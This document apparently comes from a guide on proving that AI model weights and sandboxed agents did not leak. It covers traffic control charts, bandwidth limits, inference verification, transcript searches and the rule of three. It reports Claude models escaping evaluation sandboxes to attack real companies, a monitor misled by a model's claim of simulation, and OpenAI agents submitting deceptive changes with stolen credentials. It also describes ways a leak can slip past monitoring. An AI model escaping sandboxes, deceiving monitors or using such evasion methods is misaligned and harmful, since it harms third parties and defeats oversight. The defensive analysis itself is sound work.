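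A reading can vary too little. If daily traffic has a standard deviation of 10 GB (roughly how far a typical day is from the average), the standard deviation over any 30 days should fall between about 7.4 and 12.6 GB 95% of the time. If the 30-day figure is only 2 GB, something has changed. The sensor may be repeating old values, traffic may have reached a limit, or someone may be adjusting traffic to keep the total steady. The developer should set an alarm for unusually low variation as well as for high totals.

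### Detecting a slow leak of weights

Suppose a cluster holding 1 TB of weights sends out an average of 200 GB a day, with a standard deviation of 10 GB. Assume the daily totals are independent and normally distributed. An intruder starts sending out the weights at 5 GB a day, so the whole copy would take 200 days.

The simplest alarm goes off when a day's total exceeds 230 GB, which is three standard deviations above the average. Without a leak, the chance of an alarm is 0.00135 a day, or about one false alarm every 740 days. The leak raises the average to 205 GB, so 230 GB is only 2.5 standard deviations above it, and the daily chance of an alarm rises to 0.0062. The alarm takes about 161 days on average to go off, by which time 805 GB has leaked.

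The alarm is slow because it judges each day separately and ignores a long run of slightly high totals. A *control chart* is a method, first used in factories, for distinguishing a real change from ordinary variation. One type, the *cumulative-sum chart*, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses from day to day. If *xₙ* is the traffic on day *n* in gigabytes, the developer first expresses it in standard deviations from the average:

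*zₙ* = (*xₙ* − 200) / 10.

It then updates a running sum, which starts at zero and cannot go below it:

*Sₙ* = max(0, *Sₙ₋₁* + *zₙ* − 0.25).

The alarm goes off when the sum exceeds the threshold of 8. The 0.25 is the *allowance*, which is commonly half the increase the developer wants to detect, here 5 GB or 0.5 standard deviations. Without a leak, the allowance lowers the sum by an average of 0.25 a day, so it usually stays near zero. With the leak, the sum rises by an average of 0.25 a day.

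Six days of the leak might look like this:

| Day | Traffic (GB) | *zₙ* | *zₙ* − 0.25 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 207 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 196 | −0.4 | −0.65 | 0 |
| 3 | 212 | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 205 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 209 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.85 |
| 6 | 203 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 1.90 |

None of these totals is unusual, but the sum is already climbing. At 0.25 a day it would take about 32 days to reach 8. A standard approximation, due to the statistician David Siegmund, also allows for the sum stopping at zero and overshooting the threshold. If *d* is the average daily change before the stop at zero, and *b* is the threshold plus 1.166, then

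average days to an alarm ≈ (*e*^(−2*db*) + 2*db* − 1) / (2*d*²).

With the leak, *d* = 0.25 and *b* = 9.166, so 2*db* = 4.583 and the average time to an alarm is (0.010 + 4.583 − 1) / 0.125, or about 29 days. By then 145 GB has leaked. Without a leak, *d* = −0.25, and the average is (97.8 − 4.583 − 1) / 0.125, or about 740 days. The chart therefore gives false alarms about as often as the daily alarm does, but detects this leak more than five times as fast.

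For other leaks, the average results, with rounding, are:

| Leak per day | Days to daily alarm | Data gone | Days to chart's alarm | Data gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 536 | 536 GB | 264 | 264 GB |
| 5 GB | 161 | 805 GB | 29 | 145 GB |
| 10 GB | 44 | 440 GB | 11.4 | 114 GB |
| 20 GB | 6.3 | 126 GB | 5.2 | 104 GB |
| 50 GB | 1.0 | 51 GB | 2.1 | 107 GB |

The daily alarm is faster for a very large leak, so it makes sense to run both and accept somewhat more false alarms.

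In real traffic, the days are not independent if weekends are quiet or one busy day tends to follow another. Comparing each day with the same weekday in earlier weeks helps account for quiet weekends.

The average is also an estimate. If it comes from 30 days of measurements, it will typically be off by about 1.8 GB. If the developer sets the average 1.8 GB too high, the chart takes about 57 days to detect the 5 GB leak instead of 29. If the average is 1.8 GB too low, the chart gives a false alarm about every 135 days.

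### The smallest leak a steady month can rule out

After a steady month, the developer needs to know the *smallest detectable leak*, which is the smallest leak that would probably have shown up in the reading. It depends on how much the reading normally varies, how long the period is, and what chances of a false alarm and of a missed leak the developer accepts.

The total over 30 independent days has a standard deviation of 10 × √30, or about 55 GB. If the developer accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm, it sets the limit 2.33 standard deviations above the usual monthly total of 6,000 GB. To have a 90% chance of exceeding that limit, a leak must add 3.61 standard deviations (2.33 + 1.28), which is about 198 GB over the month, or 6.6 GB a day.

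If all four conditions hold, a month of steady readings is good evidence that nobody sent out a full 1 TB copy that month, but weak evidence against a 50 GB leak. Measuring over a longer period can detect a slower leak, but more data can get out before the leak is detectable. Over 120 days, the smallest detectable leak falls to 3.3 GB a day, which adds up to about 395 GB.

An intruder may not need to send the full terabyte. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed small models much further than developers do for ordinary use, then partly restored their performance by retraining them. They shrank a model with 1.5 billion parameters about 16-fold, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. The score of a 7-billion-parameter model compressed to 1.5 bits per parameter fell more, from 70.5% to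 48.5%, though that model also received much less retraining. Other measurements suggested that larger models may compress better, but the researchers didn't fully evaluate those models.

If 16-fold compression worked on the 1 TB model, the intruder would need to send only 62.5 GB. At 5 GB a day, this would take less than 13 days, well before the chart's average of 29 days. If the intruder spread the transfer evenly over the month, it would be about 2 GB a day, and the monthly test would have only a 12% chance of detecting it. A developer that monitors traffic to protect weights should therefore use the compressed size to calculate the smallest leak that matters.

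Brown and colleagues also modeled a theft through the responses of a public AI service. In the model, the chance of success over *T* days is (1 − *p*)ᵀ, where *p* is the daily chance of detection, which they set at 0.1%. For a 3.6 TB model and a text-only service, about 0.6 GB could leave each day by their highest estimates. The theft would then take 6,000 days and have a 0.2% chance of success. With 32-fold compression, it would take 188 days and have an 83% chance. The calculation assumes that *p* stays the same however fast the data leaves, which would not be true of real monitoring, and such strong compression would damage the stolen copy. But it shows that a small daily chance of detection protects a large file far better than a small file.

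The developer can detect smaller leaks by reducing the unexplained variation. Suppose it subtracts the size of every logged response from each day's total, and the remainder has a standard deviation of 1 GB. A 5 GB leak outside those responses is then five standard deviations, and an alarm set at three standard deviations has a 98% chance of detecting it on the first day. However, this doesn't help detect data hidden in the responses, because the developer subtracts that data too.

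### Limiting outbound data

A limit on outbound traffic gives evidence that does not depend on anyone noticing a change. If a cluster can send out at most 1 GB a day, no more than 30 GB can have left over its network in 30 days. The developer only has to show that the limit worked and covered every network connection.

When Anthropic introduced stronger security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding its model weights. Security systems could also detect a possible theft from unusual bandwidth use and block the traffic. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to be low enough that even an intruder who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected. To set the limits, the company also had to find out how data was leaving its internal systems, which helps with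 the inventory of paths.

Anthropic listed the outbound limits again in its February 2026 risk report, among ten notable controls on model weights. The company said its program did not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with novel methods. According to rud.is, the August report still lists outbound limits but redacts caveats on six of the ten controls, without showing which six. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the outbound limits have a known weakness.

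Network limits also don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) proposes 262 security controls against 31 attack methods feasible for organized criminals or insiders, so the developer needs evidence about much more than its network traffic.

A cluster that serves customers can't have a very low limit. In the traffic example, a limit of 230 GB a day would not stop a 5 GB leak on an average day. An intruder who replaced all the ordinary traffic could take the whole terabyte in five days, although customers would notice.

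Compressing the legitimate traffic allows a tighter limit. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, used language models to compress chatbot text to about a tenth of its size without losing anything. On the same measure, gzip, a common compression program, reduced it only to about three quarters. If all 200 GB in the example were text that shrank to 20 GB, and the variation shrank in proportion, the smallest detectable leak over 30 days would fall from 198 GB to about 20 GB, well below the 62.5 GB of the compressed weights. Images, audio and video would shrink less because services usually compress them already.

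The researchers also tested a much stricter arrangement, in which the most capable model only answers yes-or-no questions from a smaller model, which uses the answers to write the response. With ten answers, or ten bits, the smaller model solved 23–72% of the problems that only stronger models had solved on easier tests, and 7–38% on harder ones. On the easier tests, it did about as well when it answered its own questions. The arrangement would leave an intruder very little bandwidth, but users would often get worse answers.

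### Checking the responses for hidden data

Even a tight limit has to let responses through, and an intruder who controls the server could hide weights in them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check for this. A language model chooses each *token* (a word or part of one) partly at random, and a number called the *seed* determines the random choices. The developer logs each prompt, response and seed, then reruns a random sample on a separate, trusted server. A token that the model would have been very unlikely to produce with that seed is suspicious.

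The check limits how much data an intruder can leak without triggering an alarm, though it doesn't stop slow leaks. For one model with 30 billion parameters, the researchers estimated that less than 0.5% of the outgoing information could carry hidden data. If 1 TB leaves each day, stealing a 1 TB model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. This result assumes that the intruder can't change the logs, predict the sample or use other channels, such as timing.

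Honest servers also produce unexpected tokens, because small rounding differences between machines can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found at least one mismatch in 41–87% of ordinary responses, depending on the model. When they used the 2025 method to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, ordinary traffic set it off in nearly every trial. The 2025 work had left open how to combine evidence from many responses.

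They combine it much as a cumulative-sum chart does, but by multiplying. The evidence starts at 1. After each response, the monitor multiplies it by

1 + *λ*(*A* − *q*),

where *A* is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if not, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often this happens on honest servers, and *λ* sets how strongly the monitor reacts. For example, if *q* is 10% and *λ* is 2, a suspicious response multiplies the evidence by 2.8 and any other response by 0.8. On an honest server with that rate, the average factor is exactly 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. The full method averages seven such calculations, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch, and raises an alarm at 200.

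This monitor has at most a 1% chance of ever giving a false alarm, provided that the baseline still applies. A cumulative-sum chart, by contrast, will eventually give one. The developer has to measure the baseline on trusted responses and may need to measure it again if the prompts, the model or the serving software changes.

In tests on four models, the monitor detected every simulated leak by an intruder who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. Intruders who knew the seed could hide data only where the choice between two tokens was very close. On one model, the monitor always detected such a leak at 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 responses. On another, whose honest mismatches were harder to distinguish from the leak, it never detected a leak of 0.030 bits per token within the test's 250 responses. At that rate, leaking 1 TB of weights would take about 260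 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit cryptographic key would take only about 8,400.

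## Searching the records for leaks that nobody noticed

Live monitoring catches a leak only if somebody has built an alarm for it. To claim that a restriction held over past months, a developer also has to search its old records for leaks that set off no alarm. There are usually too many transcripts for people to read, so the developer narrows them down in stages. It defines the set of runs to search, applies a filter that takes little compute, reads what the filter flags and investigates anything suspicious. It then estimates how many leaks the search would have missed.

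### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began looking for similar cases in its own cybersecurity evaluations. It found three the next day and a fourth in August. In each case, Claude got out through the open connection in Irregular's environment during a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model breaks into a fictional target to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

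| Model | Runs | What it did outside the sandbox | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target and copied data about its users | July 24 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package, then used a security company's leaked credentials to reach its database | July 24 |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application | July 24 |
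| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Took over a third party's system and read one person's private information | August |

The research model stopped when it concluded that the company was real. The Opus 4.6 version had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it from ending the task.

According to Anthropic, Claude never tried to conceal what it had done. The transcripts recorded the attacks, and Anthropic found three of them within a day once it looked. The earliest of those three had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the January case for about seven. Casar wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Before July, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but it generally ran automated reviews afterward on only a sample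 of transcripts.

### Choosing the runs to search

Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 evaluation runs, found three incidents in six runs. Anthropic used an "agentic search", in which an AI agent searches the transcripts, because there were so many of them and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic came across the set of runs that this search had left out and found the January incident in it.

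Anthropic found the missing set because it needed the transcripts for something else. A developer can do this kind of check deliberately by taking its list of runs from a system independent of the search, such as the scheduler that starts the runs or the bills for computing time. The developer then needs to explain any run on that list whose transcript was not in the search.

After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. The search also covered many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of subagents, which are models that carry out parts of a task for another model. It found the same four incidents and "no other cases of similar or worse severity."

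That result does not rule out milder cases, and Anthropic disclosed some on October 9. Claude had submitted real government forms, run commands on a university's server and got around restrictions on public data. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that the company discovered these cases in late September and judged that they had minimal impact. By then, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, Anthropic had extended its review beyond sealed evaluations to tests on live websites, its staff's own use of Claude and training environments with internet access. A search for serious intrusions cannot support a developer's claim that nothing leaked if the claim counts every forbidden request as a leak.

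Sampling also lowers coverage. rud.is lists the shares of internal traffic that Anthropic's offline monitors read as of August. One monitor read every response with written reasoning from common agent software. Another, which also saw the prompts, read 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models used tools, and about 0.02% of the rest.

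Suppose a monitor samples actions independently at these rates. At 0.2%, it would nearly always miss a single forbidden request, because the chance of sampling any one action is 1 in 500. If a leak takes 100 actions, the chance of sampling at least one of them is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or 18%. At 25%, the chance is 94% for a leak that takes only ten actions, so the monitor would probably sample part of a ten-hour attack.

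### Filtering the transcripts

The filter has to use little compute because it runs on every transcript. In its wider search, Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses. This flagged 9.2 million of the 481 million transcripts, or about 1.9%.

A filter should flag far too much, since nobody will look again at what it discards, but it must discard enough to reduce the reading. Anthropic tested the classifiers that guard its public models on the transcripts of the three July incidents. The classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of every transcript, long before Claude reached the internet, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would presumably flag every other hacking exercise too, so a search that used them as its filter would still involve reading nearly all the cybersecurity runs.

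Each path out needs a filter suited to it. Scanning transcripts for web addresses is a sensible way to look for internet access from sealed sandboxes. The scan would miss data that one run left for another in shared storage, and it could miss a connection if the model had falsified the results in its transcript. It is also little use for tests on live websites, because those transcripts all contain web addresses, even when the model did nothing forbidden. For those runs, the filter could compare each address and form submission with what the task allowed.

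### Reading what the filter flags

A person who spent ten minutes on each of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would need nearly 800 working years to read them all. Anthropic had Claude read them instead. AI makes searches this large possible, but developers have to plan for its mistakes.

Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors on the July incidents. The monitor is a Claude Opus 4.8 model instructed to look for sabotage and unusually reckless actions, followed by a second filter. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, so it would probably have missed that incident. The monitor treated the attack as permitted because Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50% of the actions.

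Removing the reasoning does not always help. The monitor flagged nothing in the research model's run when given only the actions and results. It would have flagged the run with the reasoning included, but probably only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. A developer should have each transcript read twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either reading raises a flag. The developer could also show the reader one result at a time. When Anthropic gave fresh copies of Mythos 5 single results from the incident without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognize that the system was real than Mythos 5 had been during the run.

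The reader's instructions also matter. A classifier from Anthropic's coding product would have blocked 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident and 55% in the Opus 4.7 incident, but only 7% in the research model's incident. Anthropic thinks the last figure may be low because the research model's run looked like an ordinary exercise and the classifier had been told not to block intended exercise activity. To search for leaks, it is probably better to ask the reader whether the run contacted any system outside its list of targets. The reader can answer that without deciding whether the model meant well or whether hacking was part of the task.

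METR had similar trouble in its investigation of the OpenAI agents. It had GPT-5.6 Sol read all roughly 1,300 transcripts twelve times, each time looking for a different kind of behavior and rating the notable entries from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then studied the highest-rated entries and some random ones. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR's staff could check only part of it.

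Some of the errors were simple. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for agents that had considered alerting humans returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real.

METR also found that the analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change.

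The readers might also have misled METR on purpose. About 5% of the agents in the attack were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR saw no sign that the readers lied, but it is not confident that it would have noticed. A developer can reduce this risk by having a model from a different family, preferably from another company, read at least some of the transcripts.

Human reviewers can also dismiss a correct result. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed automated flags on flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The search record should state who dismissed each flag and why, so that someone else can recheck a sample of the dismissals. Reviewers also see only what the earlier stages pass on. According to rud.is, Anthropic's offline monitoring sends about 50 transcripts a week to researchers.

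### Investigating a suspected leak

An investigator first has to establish whether anything crossed the boundary, preferably from a record made outside the sandbox. Transcripts contain the model's own account of events, which was wrong in the Mythos 5 case. Casar had specifically asked Anthropic about evidence other than transcripts. Network logs are the obvious source, and Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed both the transcripts and the logs more thoroughly.

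An investigator who finds one leak should look for others like it. When Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's system, it found accounts left by earlier intruders, with names such as "ctf@example.com" (CTF stands for capture the flag). Anthropic suspects that other AI instances created them. A clue like this in one transcript is a reason to search all the others for mentions of the same company. Investigators can also search for the route a model used to get out. The January run got out the same way as the research model, so if Anthropic had searched every stored transcript for that route after finding it in July, it might have discovered the fourth incident sooner.

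The developer also has to decide when to stop other work and whom to tell. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day its first review began, before it had confirmed any incident. It notified Irregular and the three organizations on July 27. It took ten days to deal with the false homicide tip and, according to ITmedia, told the Philadelphia police on October 8, after finishing its technical checks.

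A search of old records can't show what happened after the last transcript searched. Ghaffary quotes a White House statement that Anthropic had reported "no ongoing similar activity" after the October cases. A developer can support a statement about the present only if it has working live monitors or has closed the route.

### Calculating the share of leaks found

A leak has to get through three stages to be discovered. It has to be in the records that the developer searches, the filter has to flag it, and the reader has to recognize it. The share of leaks that the search finds is therefore

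share found = coverage × filter sensitivity × reader sensitivity.

A stage's *sensitivity* is the share of the leaks reaching it that it passes on. Suppose there were 100 leaks, the records cover 90% of them, the filter flags 80% of those, and the reader recognizes 75% of the flagged leaks. Then 90 leaks are in the records, the filter flags 72 and the reader finds 54. The search misses almost half of the leaks even though each stage passes on at least 75% of those that reach it. A perfect reader would raise the total to 72, and adding a perfect filter would raise it to 90, but the search cannot find the 10 leaks that are missing from the records.

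Coverage here means the share of leaks that fall within the runs searched. A search of 99% of all runs could have very low coverage if most of the leaks happened in the other 1%. Anthropic's first search found six of the seven runs now known to have attacked outside systems, and it missed the seventh because that run was not in the set searched. Its coverage was therefore at most 86%, since some leaks may still be unknown.

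The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is weak evidence that it is sensitive. If the filter and reader together find a share *s* of leaks, the chance that they find all four is *s*⁴, which is still 6% for a search that misses half of all leaks. The search's designers also knew about the four incidents, so it may have been better at finding those than at finding unfamiliar leaks.

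Anthropic could also read a random sample of the discarded transcripts, but leaks are too rare for this check to work well. The filter discarded about 472 million transcripts. If Anthropic read 100,000 of them at random and found no leaks, there could still be as many as 14,000 in the rest, at the 95% confidence level.

### Planting known cases

A developer can measure the two sensitivities by planting leaks in copies of real transcripts, mixing the copies in with the transcripts to be searched, and counting how many of the planted leaks the search finds. It should leave the original log untouched and keep a list of the planted cases, hidden from both the AI readers and the staff who review the flags.

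The planted leaks should be as hard to find as real ones. In the Opus 4.7 transcript that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took more than 1,800 actions against its intended target before it found the real company, and about 260 afterwards. A reader that reads only the beginning of a long transcript would miss a leak like that, so some planted leaks should come late. Others should come with reasoning that explains them away, as in the Mythos 5 case. Anthropic has published that transcript, and other developers could use it as a test, although a newer reader model may have seen it in training.

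Suppose the developer in the September example plants 50 such cases among the transcripts of the 1,286 runs that its claim still covers. The filter flags 45 of them, and the reader recognizes 36 of those 45.

| Stage | Planted cases reaching it | Passed on | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Reader | 45 | 36 | 80% |
| Both together | 50 | 36 | 72% |

With only 50 cases, the true combined figure could be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. The 14 misses can also show gaps in the search. For example, if the filter dropped all five cases in which data went into the mirror's storage, it fails to cover that path. The developer can repair the filter and repeat the search, but it needs new planted cases to measure the improvement because it has tuned the filter to the old ones.

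### Checking coverage against a second record

To check whether the search set is complete, the developer needs a second record of the same events, made separately from the first, because cases planted in the set cannot test this. In the OpenAI investigation, METR could use the messages that agents had written on the board in the package service. Each message should also have appeared in the transcript of the agent that wrote it, so METR could pick messages at random and check whether it had the matching transcripts.

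METR first checked whether transcripts were missing in early August, when it had about 285. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the flaws the agents had used. Of 15 sampled messages about the attack, METR could trace only three to an agent in the set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the set held roughly 30% of the activity.

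OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. This time OpenAI had searched for any run that mentioned the message board's location. Such a search depends much less on guessing how an agent would misbehave, because an agent could hardly use the board without its location appearing in the transcript.

METR repeated its check on the combined set of about 1,300 transcripts. It drew 100 random messages from July 7 to 13, leaving out files, and told an AI agent to search exhaustively for the origin of each one. The agent traced 93 messages to the exact action that sent them. It traced another six to an agent in the set but not to a particular action, and could not trace the last one.

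METR concluded from this that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board. A sample of 100 with one failure is just enough to support "over 95%" at the usual confidence level. METR estimated that its records captured a smaller share of the activity, a bit over 90%, because many transcripts had gaps. Some ended while the agent was still sending messages, in one case about three and a half hours too early. Others were missing a stretch because of a container reset. One agent wondered in its reasoning about messages under its own name that it did not remember sending.

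A trace can fail because the transcript is missing or because the search was poor, as the difference between METR's three and OpenAI's six shows. The result is so more likely to understate coverage than overstate it. However, the check covers only activity that reached the second record. Agents also exchanged files through outside services, and a sample of board messages could not show how much of that activity METR was missing. METR's other scans suggested that it was a small share.

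The developer in the September example can use its package mirror's log as the second record. It picks 100 random downloads made during the 1,286 runs and looks for each one in the transcripts. Suppose it finds 97 and discovers that resets erased the other three. If leaks are no more likely than downloads to be missing from the transcripts, coverage is about 97%, and the search would have found 0.97 × 0.72, or about 70%, of any leaks in those runs. But the first announcement covered all 2,400 runs in the September evaluation, and only 1,286 of them have adequate records. If a leak was equally likely to occur in any of the 2,400, the chance of discovering it falls to about 37%.

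## What a period without detected leaks proves

Suppose the developer in the September example searches its transcripts and finds no leak. Its chance of discovering a leak was about 70% for the runs with adequate records and 37% for all runs, and it has to work out from these figures what it can say about leaks it may have missed. Veterinarians face the same problem when a country claims that its cattle are free of a disease because no test has found it. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) describes the task as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence."

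### How far silence lowers the chance of a leak

If 1,000 developers each have a 5% chance of having had a leak, about 50 of them will have had one. If the detection probability is 90%, 45 of the 50 notice the leak and five do not. The other 950 had no leak, so 955 developers report no leak, and five of them, or about 0.5%, are wrong. If the detection probability is only 20%, 40 of the 50 leaks go unnoticed, so 990 developers report no leak, and 40 of them, or about 4%, are wrong.

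This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If *p* is the chance of a leak before anyone looks and *d* is the detection probability, then

chance of a leak, given silence = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

| Detection probability | Starting from 1% | Starting from 5% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 4.0% | 26% |
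| 37% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 21% |
| 70% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 11% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.4% |

The starting figure is a judgment, and people will disagree about it. A developer might choose 5%, while a regulator who remembers the summer of 2026 might choose 30%. The developer should publish its detection probability so that readers can redo the calculation from their own starting figure.

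The formula leaves out false alarms. Veterinarians usually do too, because they follow up every positive test until they have confirmed it or ruled it out. A developer can leave out false alarms only if it investigates every alert as thoroughly.

A longer period without detected leaks is more reassuring for some kinds of leak than for others. An open connection may stay open for months, and each month gives the developer another chance to notice it, but new openings can appear in the meantime. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* addresses the same problem in a study of how well Australia would detect polio. Because the disease can return from abroad, older negative findings gradually lose their value, and confidence that the country is free of polio reaches a maximum that more time without a detected case cannot raise.

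For a sandbox, let *i* be the chance that a new opening appears in a given month, and let *d* be the chance of noticing an existing one that month. If *i* is smaller than *d*, then after many quiet months the chance that an unnoticed opening exists settles at

*i*(1 − *d*) / [*d*(1 − *i*)].

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a leak starts in each monitoring period (*i*) and a 50% chance that monitoring detects an ongoing leak in each period (*d*). After many periods without a detection, the chance that an undetected leak is under way is about 2%, and further periods without a detection do not lower it. If *d* is 20%, that chance is about 8%.

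A leak can also end within minutes, so the developer may have only one chance to notice it. Suppose each month has a 5% chance of such a leak, and the developer has a 90% chance of detecting it. After one month with no detected leak, the chance that the developer missed one is about 0.5%. After twelve such months, the chance of at least one missed leak is about 6%. A year without detected leaks is good evidence that leaks are rare, but the claim that nothing leaked is more likely to be wrong for the whole year than for a single month.

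### The rule of three

A developer can avoid choosing a starting probability by asking a different question: how high could the leak rate be without making the silence surprising? Suppose that every run has the same chance *r* of leaking, that the runs are independent, and that somebody notices every leak. The chance of seeing no leaks in *n* runs is then (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The upper limit on *r*, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

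(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r*, so

*r* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the *rule of three*, after 1,000 runs without a detected leak, the upper limit on the rate of detected leaks is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. At any higher rate, there would have been less than a 5% chance of detecting none. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that a new kind of operation had no deaths or complications. The paper gave the rule for series of more than 30 patients.

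If the detection probability is *d*, a run produces a detected leak with probability *r* × *d*, and the limit becomes

*r* ≈ 3/(*nd*).

With *d* at 0.6, 1,000 runs without a detected leak count as only 600, and the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long, before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

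Veterinarians often start by choosing a *design prevalence*, the lowest level of infection they want to be able to detect, and then calculate how many animals to test. Similarly, a developer that wants to rule out a leak rate of 1 in 1,000, with *d* at 0.6, needs 3/(0.001 × 0.6), or 5,000, runs without a detected leak.

In the September example, *n* is 1,286 and *d* is about 0.70, so the limit is 0.33%, or about 1 run in 300. At that rate, the developer would expect about four leaks among the 1,286 runs, and its search would have had to miss all of them.

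### Uncertainty about the detection probability

The detection probability *d* is itself an estimate. If a developer plants 20 leaks and finds them all, *d* could still be below 1, because a search with a slightly lower *d* would often find all 20 too. The chance of finding all of them is *d*²⁰, which is 5% when *d* is 0.86. The test therefore shows with 95% confidence that *d* is above about 0.86 for leaks like the planted ones. A developer with 1,000 runs and no detected leaks should use 0.86 in the formula, which gives a limit of 0.35%.

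In the September example, the search's true sensitivity could be as low as 58%. Multiplying that by the 97% coverage gives a *d* of 0.56, which makes the limit 0.42%. This limit is still slightly too low, because *d* could be lower still or the absence of detected leaks could be due to chance. To keep the overall confidence at 95%, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of each error, which means replacing the 3 in the formula with 3.7. The limit is then about 0.5%, roughly 50% higher than the first estimate.

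The average detection rate can also mislead if the search finds some kinds of leak more reliably than others. Suppose a developer plants ten leaks as outbound connections and ten as files left in shared storage, and the search finds all ten connections but only two of the files. The average is 60%, so 1,000 runs with no detected leaks seem to show that the leak rate is at most 0.5%. But if all real leaks go through storage, *d* is 20% and the upper limit is 1.5%. The developer should calculate a separate limit for each kind of leak.

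A driverless car's safety monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that assessors whose records count failures without distinguishing these two types can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to be cautious. An AI developer whose records contain only "no incidents" has even less detail to work with.

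The formula also assumes that the monitor misses each leak independently, but a monitor that is switched off misses them all. If there is a 10% chance that the monitor was off for the whole period, a sandbox that leaked on every run would still have had a 10% chance of showing no detected leaks. No number of runs without a detected leak can then give 95% confidence in any upper limit on the leak rate. More such runs can't reduce that 10%, but testing the monitor with known leaks throughout the period can.

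### Anthropic's 141,006 runs

Before July 23, 2026, Anthropic knew of no case in which Claude had attacked outside systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. Applying the rule of three to the 141,006 runs Anthropic later reviewed would have put the rate of such attacks below 2.1 per 100,000. The review, published on July 30, found six runs with such attacks, or 4.3 per 100,000, which is twice that limit.

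The arithmetic would have been correct, but 3/*n* is valid only if somebody notices every leak. Anthropic had been reviewing only a sample of transcripts. If *d* had been 50%, the limit would have been 4.3 per 100,000, the same as the rate the review found. If *d* had been 10%, it would have been 21 per 100,000.

The missed runs also give an estimate of how good detection was at the time. Anthropic noticed none of the seven known runs, including the January one, as they happened. The chance of missing all seven is (1 − *d*)⁷, which is 5% when *d* is 35%, so *d* was probably below that. However, four of the runs attacked the same company, and a monitor that missed one would probably have missed the others. Counting those four as one incident leaves four incidents in total and raises the limit on *d* to 53%. Neither figure applies to later evaluations, for which Anthropic has added live monitoring.

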